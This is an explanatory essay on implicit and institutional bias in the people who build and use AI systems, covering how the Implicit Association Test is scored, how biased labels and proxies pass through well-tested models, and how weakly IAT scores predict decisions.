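# Implicit and institutional bias in the people who build and deploy AI, and whether training counters it

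## What implicit and institutional bias are, and where people's choices shape an AI system

Implicit bias is an association or preference about a social group that affects a person's judgement unintentionally, and often without their noticing. Institutional bias occurs when an organisation's ordinary rules and practices disadvantage a group, whether or not anyone there intends it. Both matter to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems depend on human decisions at every stage. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program (the model) finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. People choose the examples, decide what the model should predict, and act on its predictions when handling a job application or a patient's file. A common remedy is to teach all these people about bias, in the hope that they will decide more fairly.

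### Bias in statistics, law and psychology

In statistics, bias is error that consistently runs in one direction, whether or not prejudice is involved. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a guidance document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrast it with random error, which may distort any single result but balances out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased, while one whose readings scatter evenly around the right weight has only random error.

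US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means that someone fares worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means that a policy neutral on its face harms a protected group disproportionately. Federal hiring guidelines include a rule of thumb for disparate impact called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a gap as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, which is below the threshold. Courts have also considered whether chance could explain the gap, and federal appeals courts disagree on whether the gap must also be large in practical terms. Disability cases often depend on whether a test screened out a particular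 person, so equal average results for disabled and other applicants don't rule out discrimination.

Psychologists use "bias" to mean a systematic departure from rational judgement. Many biases come from heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work well but sometimes lead to errors. In anchoring, a standard example, people who see a number before making an estimate tend to give an estimate too close to that number.

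Bias in one of these senses can occur without bias in another. A model that accurately predicts who will stay in a job for a year, and so has no statistical bias, could still reject one group at twice the rate of another because that group lives further from the workplace. A recruiter might also have strong private associations that don't show up in the hiring figures.

### Implicit bias and open prejudice

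In the White House fact sheet *Implicit Bias*, Handelsman and Sakraney (2015) distinguish implicit from explicit bias partly by how each can be detected. Explicit bias consists of attitudes that people hold consciously and will report. A survey question can detect it (do you agree that boys are better than girls at maths?), and an argument can address it. Implicit bias occurs in people who intend to be fair and believe they are, so asking them about it is fairly useless.

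The fact sheet and NIST's glossary both call implicit bias "unconscious", which is probably too strong. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) describes a long disagreement over the word "implicit". Some psychologists apply it to automatic mental processes. Greenwald and his co-authors prefer to apply it to indirect measures of attitudes, because researchers can easily agree on whether a test uses direct questions but not on how automatic a mental process is. An indirect test doesn't show that people are unaware of the associations it measures.

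Researchers have two main ways to look for implicit bias. One is a randomised experiment in which evaluators all read the same résumé, with a man's or a woman's name assigned at random. If the man's name gets more offers, the name caused the difference. This method measures decisions, which are what ultimately matter, but only as an average across evaluators. It also can't by itself distinguish implicit bias from prejudice that evaluators conceal. Handelsman and Sakraney treat the gap as implicit bias when the evaluators believe they have no preference.

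### How the Implicit Association Test works

The other method is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task. Words and pictures appear on a screen one at a time, and the person presses a left or right key to put each into its category. The person never gives an opinion about anybody. The test is based on the idea that two categories are easier to sort with the same key if the person already links them in their mind.

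Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, set out the standard sequence of seven blocks. For a test of racial attitudes, one ordering looks like this:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | Pleasant words and White faces | Unpleasant words and Black faces |
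| 4 | 40 | As in block 3 | As in block 3 |
| 5 | 40 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 | 20 | Pleasant words and Black faces | Unpleasant words and White faces |
| 7 | 40 | As in block 6 | As in block 6 |

Half the participants see the two pairings in the opposite order because practice with one pairing can interfere with the other. The long fifth block retrains participants' fingers to reduce this interference.

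Turning response times into a score takes a few steps. The scoring program discards any response slower than ten seconds. It drops a participant altogether if more than a tenth of the responses took under 300 milliseconds, since such people are usually hammering the keys. A wrong answer costs time: the program replaces it with the block's average correct time plus 600 milliseconds, or else the clock runs until the person presses the right key. The program then averages the times within each of the four combined blocks and computes

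$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{M_6 - M_3}{s_{3,6}} + \frac{M_7 - M_4}{s_{4,7}}\right)$$

where $M_3$ is the average time in block 3, and $s_{3,6}$ is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of that person's times across blocks 3 and 6 together. To take invented numbers, suppose someone averages 800 milliseconds in block 3 and 900 in block 6, with a spread of 250. That gives 100/250 = 0.4. If blocks 4 and 7 also give 0.4, the score is 0.4. A positive score here means that the person sorted faster when White faces shared a key with pleasant words.

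The new scoring divides the raw gap by the spread of the person's own response times because people who respond slowly produce larger raw gaps whatever their associations are. Across four versions of the test on a public website, the average correlation between response time and the size of the effect was about 0.16 under the older scoring and 0.04 under the new one.

A score of 0.4 is still weak evidence about one person. Project Implicit, the website where the public can take the test, used to call 0.15 a weak bias, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling each participant's responses. Around a score of 0.35, the 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.68, or from practically no bias to a strong one. Scores also vary when people retake the test. Greenwald and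 colleagues put the average correlation between two sittings at 0.50, over 58 studies. They consider that adequate for comparing groups but not for diagnosing an individual, though in one data set the average of eight sittings over two years reached a reliability of 0.89.

Researchers also disagree about whether a score of zero on the Implicit Association Test means no racial preference. Blanton and co-authors claimed in 2015 that the point of no preference is about half a standard deviation higher, which would mean the test finds White preference in too many people. Greenwald and colleagues respond with an analysis of 36 studies whose results fit the usual zero almost exactly. Another dispute is over how well scores predict people's decisions. A positive score also does not make someone prejudiced in the everyday sense of endorsing hostile attitudes, as Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji explain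 to visitors to their website.

### How a rule comes to disadvantage people unnoticed

Institutional bias can exist even when nobody holds a biased association. The example in the White House fact sheet is a university department that holds faculty meetings when parents have to collect their children from day care. Handelsman and Sakraney explain that departments often set such schedules when most of the faculty were men whose wives stayed at home with the children. The time suited those men, and nobody chose it to exclude anyone.

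The arrangement could then last for decades, because each year's timetable copies the previous one and nobody decides on the hour again. The senior professors who could move the meeting have grown-up children, or someone at home, so the hour causes them no difficulty. The burden falls on the junior lecturer who leaves early, and her colleagues may take her absence as a personal choice or a lack of commitment. The minutes list who attended but not who would have attended at eleven in the morning, so nobody can see the difference.

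This is why researchers study institutional bias by comparing institutions with different policies, or one institution before and after a change. At many universities, for instance, the proportion of women faculty who received tenure rose after the universities made their tenure timetables more flexible. Handelsman and Sakraney concede that such a pattern can't prove the policy was responsible. But a department that has always met at five o'clock can't make even this weak comparison. The fact sheet lists other inherited rules that deserve suspicion, including promotion timelines that overlap with women's prime child-bearing years and compulsory functions on religious holidays.

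Handelsman and Sakraney discuss institutional bias as something that implicit bias can influence. A later project distinguished the two more clearly. In October 2015 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Office of Personnel Management set up a group to reduce "implicit, institutional, or explicit bias" in science and engineering. The clearer distinction seems right, because a head of department with no stereotypes about parents can still keep holding a five o'clock meeting that is hard for parents to attend, and a course on her own mental associations would not change the meeting time.

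Unrepresentative data is a separate problem. People who speak English as a second language use voice assistants less, so a company that retrains its assistant on recordings of its most frequent users will have few recordings of these speakers. Collecting more would help. In the faculty meetings example, however, more data would not remove the bias, because even a complete attendance record for every professor in the country would still reflect the effect of the meeting time. Schwartz and colleagues make the general point that a dataset can be representative and still contain entrenched historical bias.

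### NIST's three categories and its warning about awareness

Schwartz and colleagues sort AI bias into systemic, statistical and human categories. They mostly use "systemic" for what others call institutional bias. Statistical bias includes unrepresentative samples and computational faults, such as a model that fits its training examples so closely that it performs poorly on new ones. Human bias includes implicit bias, anchoring, groupthink and over-reliance on automated systems. When NIST announced the document, it illustrated the categories with an iceberg, with technical bias above the water and human and systemic bias below. The iceberg shows where people have tended to look, not how much harm each kind of bias does. The categories also overlap. For example, a low performance rating could reflect both a manager's associations and a company rule about hours.

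The document says of the usual remedy that "simply increasing awareness of bias does not ensure control over it," because mental shortcuts operate without intention and knowing about them doesn't stop them. This is an inference from the psychology of judgement, and a trial of training could contradict it. Handelsman and Sakraney are more hopeful. They accept that attempts to reduce implicit bias itself often have only temporary effects, and propose instead to make people aware of it and have them check their judgements deliberately. Both documents treat the association as likely to persist, but they differ on how far a person who knows about it can keep it out of a decision, which experiments can test.

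The NIST document by Schwartz and colleagues is voluntary guidance. In May 2026 NIST's website still offered it for download, with no notice of withdrawal or replacement, and NIST's *AI Research* (2020), a web page last updated in February 2025, calls it "a first step forward". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, the broader guidance that the bias document supports. Slides from March 2026 (NIST, 2026) listed the revised framework as work still to come. The instruction does not mention the bias document, which has its own passage recommending diversity, equity and inclusion in AI teams.

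### One hiring model, from purpose to use

Schwartz and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into pre-design, design and development, and deployment, with testing throughout. To see who decides what, suppose a warehouse company wants a model to screen job applicants.

Executives and the head of personnel make the first decisions, which concern problem framing: what the system is for, what it predicts and which data count. They may conclude that too many new staff quit, though they could also have concluded that the shifts are badly arranged, which a screening model won't fix. They want good employees, but no database records who is one. So a product manager, perhaps at an outside supplier, picks a target for the model to predict, in this case whether a new hire stays for twelve months. This target is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the quantity that matters. A father who leaves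 because the evening shift clashes with school hours now counts as a bad hire, even if nobody involved thinks badly of fathers.

Data engineers then look for examples. Researchers and developers tend to "go where the data is", a phrase Schwartz and colleagues quote, and fit their question to whatever records exist. Here that means payroll files, which don't show how rejected applicants would have done. The engineers also choose the inputs. Two options from the NIST document are the length of an applicant's previous job and the distance from home to the workplace. Distance may well predict quitting, since long commutes tire people out, but using it also lowers the scores of whole neighbourhoods. A short stay in the last job may mean only that the bus was unreliable. Deleting race from the files doesn't solve this, because a model can often infer it from a postcode. Records from marginalised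 groups may also have more gaps, so an engineer who discards incomplete records may discard more of theirs.

Each example also needs a label, the answer that the model learns to reproduce. The payroll system can supply the label "stayed twelve months". If the company wants to predict strong performance instead, the label will probably be an old rating by a supervisor who didn't know it would be used to train a model. If supervisors marked people down for missing meetings after five o'clock, the training data records the day-care problem as poor performance. Other companies pay labellers (also called annotators or raters) to score recorded interviews, and a labeller's reaction to an accent can affect the score. The labellers may follow instructions written by a manager who never sees the recordings.

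Data scientists do most of the testing, and they choose the measure of success and the groups to compare. They usually check predictions against labels held back from training, so a fault common to all the labels won't show up as an error. A company lawyer may ask for the four-fifths ratio. There are many other definitions of fairness, and some conflict. One requires that a score of 70% mean the same chance of staying in every group. Another requires that average scores match across groups among the people who stay, and also among the people who leave. Outside special cases, no model can satisfy both, so somebody has to choose between them. An executive also has to decide whether the result is good enough to release.

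When the company deploys the model, the personnel department sets a cut-off score, and nobody reads the applications that fall below it. Recruiters see the scores of everyone else. They are experts in hiring and usually had no part in designing the model. Some will defer to the score because it looks more objective than their own impressions. Others will follow it when it agrees with what they already thought of a candidate and ignore it when it doesn't, which NIST's glossary calls selective adherence. Someone may later use the same model to score applicants for office jobs, though nobody tested it for those. The next version will be trained on payroll records, which will include none of the people the model rejected.

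## How a biased label or target passes through a model that tests well

The warehouse company's data scientists would miss any bias that their training and test labels share. According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), researchers who study how people and algorithms decide together usually make the same mistake of measuring accuracy against whatever labels the existing data contains. A little algebra shows how this can go wrong and when it doesn't.

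### The label-bias equation

Suppose a share $p$ of a group is truly qualified for a job. Labellers mark a share $s$ of the qualified people as qualified, and they also wrongly mark a share $f$ of the unqualified people as qualified. The share of the group with a positive label is then

$$r = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

Statisticians call $s$ the sensitivity and $1-f$ the specificity. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) uses these to describe a labeller's bias. A labeller can disadvantage women by overlooking more qualified women (a lower $s$ for women) or by labelling more unqualified men as qualified (a higher $f$ for men). If there are no false positives, the equation becomes $r = ps$. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, use this form for crime, where police miss some offences. They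 assume that police never arrest an innocent person, which they admit is implausible but which keeps the algebra simple.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified. The labellers judge group A correctly. In group B they reject 20% of the qualified people, so $s = 0.8$ and $r = 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 500 | 500 |
| Labelled qualified | 500 | 400 |
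| Selected by a model that learns the labels perfectly | 500 | 400 |
| Model's accuracy against the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Model's accuracy against the truth | 100% | 90% |

The company can't compute the last row because it has no list of who is really qualified. Fairness checks that rely on the labels also show no problem, because the model selects everyone with a positive label in both groups. The four-fifths ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 80%, which just meets the threshold. A larger test set from the same labellers would give the same results.

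Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, define a decision-maker's systematic bias as the average difference between the rate of positive labels and the true rate. For group B, this bias is minus ten percentage points. Their proofs and the table both depend heavily on the assumption that a model learns its training labels perfectly.

### When a model copies the bias

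Suppose the labellers had picked the 100 rejected people in group B at random. Nothing in the applications would then distinguish them from the other 400 qualified people in the group, so the best a model could do is give all 500 an 80% chance of a positive label. With a cut-off of 50%, it would select all of them and the bias would disappear. But if the company had only 800 places and filled them in order of score, the 500 qualified people in group A, who score 100%, would be selected first, leaving 300 places for group B.

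Applications also rarely settle whether somebody is qualified. If a group B applicant's file suggests a 60% chance that she is qualified, her chance of a positive label is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$. She misses the 50% cut-off, while an otherwise identical applicant from group A clears it. Group B applicants effectively need a 62.5% chance of being qualified (0.5 divided by 0.8). So even random rejections do harm if they fall on one group and the model can tell who belongs to it.

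An experiment in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) fits this account. The researchers changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data and left the test data unchanged. They then measured the gap between groups in the share of actual positives the model identified. In a model predicting who earns over $50,000, the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21. In a chest X-ray model, the gap rose from 0.01 to 0.09. In a model predicting employment, the gap between ethnic groups stayed at 0.05.

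The three cases differ in how well a model can infer a person's group from the other inputs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.93 for the income data and 0.998 for the X-rays, but only 0.68 for the employment data. When a model can't separate the groups well, some of the damage falls on the advantaged group too, and the gap stays small. A shortage of data mattered much less in these tests. When Ceccon and colleagues instead removed 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data, the gap changed by at most 0.03 in all eight comparisons.

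Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, ran a similar test on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ranged from 4 to 20, as the true scores. Then they added points to the men's scores, subtracted as many from the women's, and trained models on the altered scores. The models' inputs were numerical summaries of the application text, with no field for gender. When the average shift reached 2.5 points each way, the top 20% of applicants as ranked by a model included almost no women, and the average true score of the admitted class fell. Even after the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other gendered words with neutral ones, a model could still infer gender from the applications, with a score of 0.81 on the same scale.

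Isley and colleagues also built a model that used only 396 criteria the admissions staff considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience. It predicted the altered scores less accurately than models given the full text, but predicted the true scores more accurately. A data scientist who picked the model with the best test result would therefore have picked a worse one. The criteria don't protect against every bias. When the researchers made the labels favour economics, business and engineering graduates, who were mostly men, this model also chose a lower-quality class, because degree subject was among the criteria.

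Both teams chose how much bias to inject, so neither result shows how biased real labels are. There is also some evidence from real decisions that machine learning could reduce bias instead of copying it. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found this after estimating the gender bias of human evaluators on an online micro-lending platform. The size of the risk that a model copies bias depends on the inputs, the cut-off and the labels.

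A model trained on real outcomes can favour the group a biased person discriminated against, if those outcomes are recorded only for the people he or she selected. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) derives this result for police searches. If officers search Black people on weaker suspicion, fewer of those searches turn up contraband, so a model trained on search results predicts a lower risk for Black people. The predictions become more favourable to Black people as the officers' bias increases. The result requires the officers to act on something the model can't see, such as a person's behaviour at the time. By the same logic, a hiring model trained on a manager's decisions may copy his bias against women, while one trained on how his hires performed may favour women if the only women he hired were outstanding.

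### A proxy calculation

Labellers in the first example made mistakes. With a proxy, every record can be correct and the result can still be unfair. Suppose a clinic wants to offer extra care to its sickest patients, and uses spending to stand in for illness:

$$\text{spending} = \text{need} \times \text{access}$$

Here need is what a patient's care would cost if she received all of it, and access is the share she receives. Group A has full access. Group B has access of 0.7, perhaps because its members live far from a hospital or can't take time off work. The clinic enrols everyone whose predicted cost is at least $7,000. A patient in group A qualifies with a need of $7,000, but a patient in group B must have a need of $7,000 / 0.7 = $10,000, so she has to be 43% sicker by this measure to qualify. Someone in group B with a need of $9,000 costs $6,300 and is not enrolled, while someone in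 group A with a need of $7,500 is.

A model may predict every medical bill exactly even when bills are a biased measure of medical need. Checking its predictions against next year's bills would confirm their accuracy without revealing the bias. A commercial tool that US health systems used to find high-need patients was biased in this way.

Giving the model more information can make its scores a worse guide to who will commit crimes. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) explains why, using the example of two people who have the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But he is also more likely to be arrested again,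 so a model that predicts arrests and knows his address gives him a higher score.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same problem in synthetic patient records based on real ones. They trained one model to predict spending from 150 inputs and another from 128, leaving out demographics and past costs. The smaller model identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the programme had. They also prove that when the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random error, extra inputs either help or make no difference.

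### Why more labellers may not help

A common way to improve labels is to have several people label each example and take the majority answer. If three labellers each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

If three labellers each make mistakes independently, a majority vote reduces the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, and with eleven labellers it would be about 1.2%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

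Most panels fall somewhere in between. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how many independent judges a panel of $k$ is worth at removing bias, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judges' biases:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only as much as 1.1 independent judges would. Their random errors still partly cancel, leaving 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel gives steadier answers while staying nearly as biased as one member. The formula covers only the part of the bias that varies from panel to panel, and a bias common to every possible judge remains in full.

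Voting can also strengthen a bias. If each labeller has a 70% chance of rejecting a qualified applicant who took a career break, a majority of three independent labellers will reject her 78% of the time, and a larger panel would reject her even more often. *Odds Law* (2026) contains the general result that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right.

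Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors directly. Nine language models, all released in 2024 or 2025, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges of the same quality. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy across four datasets. Human labellers did better, with ten labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset.

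These were errors about the meaning of sentences, so they don't show how often labellers share a bias against a social group. Kohli also took the majority vote of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. Liu and colleagues have the same problem, because they estimate each labeller's bias by comparing it with the majority. *JABER* (2026), which describes a method for checking labels from people and AI systems, recognises that high agreement can come from a correct label or from a shared bias. The votes alone often can't show which of these produced the agreement.

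### Measurements that would expose the error

The company needs evidence about the people its labellers rejected, and that evidence has to come from a different source. In the first example, the labellers rejected 600 people from group B, of whom 100 were qualified. If the company gave a paid work trial to 60 of the 600, chosen at random, about ten would be qualified. A similar trial of rejected people from group A would find none. The equivalent for the clinic is to count the chronic diseases of patients with equal scores. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend getting the true outcome for a subset of people even when the subset is too small to train a model.

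Where no work trial or blood test exists, a company can ask experts to judge some of the cases again. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) describes this for labellers who decide whether posts break a written policy. Experts apply the same policy to a subset of the posts, and the company compares the labellers' errors across groups. This works only if the experts don't share the labellers' bias. In *Data Bias Management*, Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2023) argue that any correction of biased labels depends on somebody's choices and so introduces its own bias. That seems a good reason to publish how the experts decided, but not to leave known errors in the data.

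Some employers would rather not hire people they had rejected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines predicting those people's missing outcomes instead, but errors in the predictions can distort the fairness measurement.

An easier check, the outcome test, uses data only on people who were selected. If the selected members of one group go on to do better than those of another, they may have been held to a higher standard. In a simulation by Arbuzov, a biased selector admitted the top 10% of a pool, and those admitted from the disfavoured group had an average chance of success of 0.341, compared with 0.177 for the others admitted. But a gap can also arise because the groups differed in average quality to begin with. The test would also miss the bias in the first example, since everyone selected from either group was qualified.

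Another check is to change the gender cues in an application and see whether the model's score changes. This detects bias in the model but doesn't identify its source. Before Isley and colleagues altered any scores, their full-text model favoured the female version of an application by about 0.6 points. They suspect the text summaries left out something relevant to admission that was correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a proxy for it.

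When no outside measurement is available, researchers can still calculate how much label bias would overturn a finding. Fogliato and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate, which suggested that the tool was fair in that sense. But if an extra 7% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, the tool could fail the same test for actual offending. A second tool, built on Pennsylvania sentencing data, failed the test on arrests but would have passed on offences if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Arrest records can't rule out gaps of this size because they don't include offences that the police missed.

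## Whether implicit bias scores predict what people decide

Finding out how rejected applicants would have done is slow and expensive, so a company might prefer to test its labellers and recruiters for implicit bias and double-check the work of the high scorers. This would help only if the scores predicted decisions. To find out whether they do, psychologists give people an IAT, observe how they treat members of different groups, and calculate the correlation ($r$) between their scores and their behaviour. A correlation of 0 means the score doesn't help predict the behaviour, and a correlation of 1 means it predicts the behaviour perfectly.

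### Three meta-analyses

In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies on whether implicit bias scores predict behavior, in areas from racial discrimination to drug use and consumer choices. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) covered only race and ethnicity and found a much weaker link between scores and behavior. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) covered social groups of all kinds and found a link that was weaker still. Greenwald, who introduced the test in 1998, co-authored the 2018 paper, so hostility to the test can't explain its result.

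| Meta-analysis | Size | Average $r$, IAT | Average $r$, stated attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues, all topics | 122 reports, 14,900 people | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| The same, Black–White behaviour only | 32 samples | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Oswald and colleagues | 46 reports, 86 samples | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Kurdi and colleagues | 217 reports, 36,071 people | 0.10 | 0.15 for attitudes, 0.08 for stereotypes |

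The first two teams disagreed mainly about which correlations to count. The 2009 team counted only those that the original researchers expected to be positive, or that there was a theoretical reason to expect to be positive. Oswald's team counted any correlation with behaviour that arguably measured discrimination. This added 33 correlations between a race IAT and the treatment of White people alone, which averaged −0.02. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) applied the 2009 rules to Oswald's data, and the average correlation for race rose to 0.20.

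The broader rule seems better for an employer, who can't discard decisions that a theory failed to predict. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek also concede that researchers had no strong theoretical reason to expect the White-only correlations to be zero. A race IAT depends as much on reactions to White faces as on reactions to Black faces.

Oswald and colleagues also reported separate correlations for different kinds of outcome. IAT scores had a correlation of 0.42 with brain activity, but only 0.14 with how people treated someone they were interacting with and 0.13 with their judgements of others. The brain-activity figure came from a few small studies, and a difference on a brain scan does not itself harm anyone. For subtle signals such as posture, the correlation was 0.07, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. This fits poorly with the common theory that implicit bias shows up most in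 spontaneous behaviour.

Kurdi and colleagues warn against relying on any single average. They estimate that the true correlation in a new study could easily fall between −0.14 and 0.32. The average was 0.37 in the 13 studies with the best methods by their criteria, which were that a study set out to test the link, compared the treatment of two groups, and measured behaviour that closely matched the content of the test. But a study may appear to have set out to test the link because its researchers happened to find one and emphasised it in their summary. And how well the test matched the behaviour made a clear difference only when the people rating the match could see each study's results. New studies with a published plan would have to confirm the 0.37.

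Most existing studies were also far too small, and Kurdi and colleagues write that many "should never have been undertaken". The median sample was 40 people, while reliably detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes 782.

It's also unclear how much the IAT improves predictions over simply asking people. After adjusting for measurement error, Kurdi and colleagues found that each method made a small independent contribution to prediction, 0.14 for the IAT and 0.11 for direct questions. But only a fifth of the studies reported the IAT's reliability, so the team had to estimate the rest statistically. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, found that the IAT didn't improve on self-report enough to matter in practice.

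More recent data haven't raised the estimate. In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, the IAT's average correlation with 250 outcomes was 0.08. There is still little field evidence. Kurdi and colleagues had 23 real-world samples, with an average correlation of 0.09, and even *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), a joint project by members of the 2009 and 2013 teams, used laboratory tasks. In one experiment with engineers, IAT scores did not correlate with the bias in the code they wrote.

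### What a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 means

Suppose a company wants to identify the more biased half of its 1,000 labellers, and flags the 500 with the highest IAT scores. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, the chance that a flagged person really belongs to the more biased half is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With $r = 0.1$ this comes to 53%, and with $r = 0.2$ to 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At $r = 0.1$ the company would flag about 266 people correctly and 234 wrongly.

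Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argue that effects this small still matter when they touch many people, or the same person many times. They illustrate the first case with police stops in New York City, where officers stopped a larger share of Black residents than of White residents. Using Oswald's correlation for race, 0.148, they calculate that the gap would be smaller by 9,976 stops a year, or 5.7% of all stops, if every officer scored one standard deviation below the IAT average rather than one above it.

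In the second case, members of one group might have a 99% chance of passing each of 25 evaluations, and members of another a 98% chance. About 78% of the first group would pass all 25, compared with about 60% of the second.

The arithmetic is right, but the police example assumes that an average taken mostly from laboratory studies applies to officers on the street, that variation between precincts matches variation between officers, and that the correlation is causal. Officers with high scores may differ from their colleagues in other ways, or work in different places. Oswald's team replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that such thought experiments rest on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions".

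Kurdi and colleagues offer a hiring example that has a more basic problem. They imagine 5.7 million vacancies, each with one man and one equally qualified woman applying. A correlation of 0.10 between implicit gender bias and hiring decisions, they write, would give 3.36 million of the jobs to men and 2.34 million to women. But that correlation describes how recruiters with high scores differ from recruiters with low ones. It doesn't say how far recruiters as a whole favour men. (Even a correlation of 0.10 between being a man and getting the job would give men 55% of the vacancies, not the 59% in the example.)

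Weak correlations between implicit bias scores and decisions don't rule out severe discrimination. If every recruiter marked women down by the same amount, the correlation would be zero, however large that amount was. Randomised résumé experiments can detect this kind of uniform bias, which correlational studies miss.

### Retesting, and telling people their scores

The IAT's average retest correlation of 0.50 means that about a third of people who score above the median on the first test will score below it on the second. People's stated views are steadier. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites a study in which race IAT scores taken two months apart correlated at 0.44, compared with 0.88 for the racial preferences people reported.

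Unreliable scores weaken any observed correlation with behaviour. If the IAT measures a stable trait with a reliability of 0.5, and researchers measure the behaviour perfectly, an observed correlation of 0.10 implies a true one of $0.10/\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.14. If the behaviour measure also has a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation is 0.20. The trait may therefore be more strongly related to behaviour than the observed correlation suggests, but this doesn't help a company predict behaviour from one noisy score for each recruiter.

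A recruiter who is told she has a "moderate" bias could therefore get a different result next month without having changed. Switching to another test wouldn't solve this. Cummins and Hussey compared six implicit measures and found wide margins of error for individuals in all of them, and the IAT and its variants were among the better ones. Kurdi and colleagues advise against using a single IAT to decide whom to hire, but say the test is valuable in research and education. An honest course instructor would present the score as a demonstration of how the test works, and probably show its margin of error.

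### The bias of crowds

Individual scores fluctuate, but group averages hardly change. To explain this, *The Bias of Crowds* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2017) proposes that the test measures how easily an association comes to mind at a given moment, which depends heavily on a person's surroundings. On this theory, one person's score is mostly noise. Averaging the scores of many people in the same place cancels the noise and reveals what their surroundings have in common, much as the average of many guesses can be accurate even when most of them are poor.

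Their evidence includes a reanalysis of an experiment on 18 college campuses. Individual students' scores on the first test and the follow-up had a correlation of only 0.25, while campus averages had a correlation of 0.72. When the researchers shuffled students at random into imaginary campuses, the correlation for campus averages fell to about 0.25, so the real campuses must have differed from one another.

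The differences needn't be large, though. Suppose that stable differences between places account for a share $c$ of the variation in scores, and everything else is independent noise. The reliability of an average over $n$ people is then

$$\frac{nc}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

If places account for just 2% of the variation, the average of 100 people has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of 1,000 has a reliability of 0.95.

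Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, argue that implicit bias is an ordinary personal trait that the test measures badly, and that averaging many people's scores removes the error. To illustrate this, they grouped scores from the Project Implicit website by day of the week. Bias was highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and the daily averages had a retest correlation of 0.95. Yet the day accounted for only 0.01% of the variation between individual scores. They considered it absurd to conclude from the stable averages that implicit bias is a property of weekdays rather than of people.

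Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) reply in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* that if discrimination across the United States really were slightly more common on Sundays, that could matter a great deal. They also accept that people and places vary, and that individuals differ more than campus averages do.

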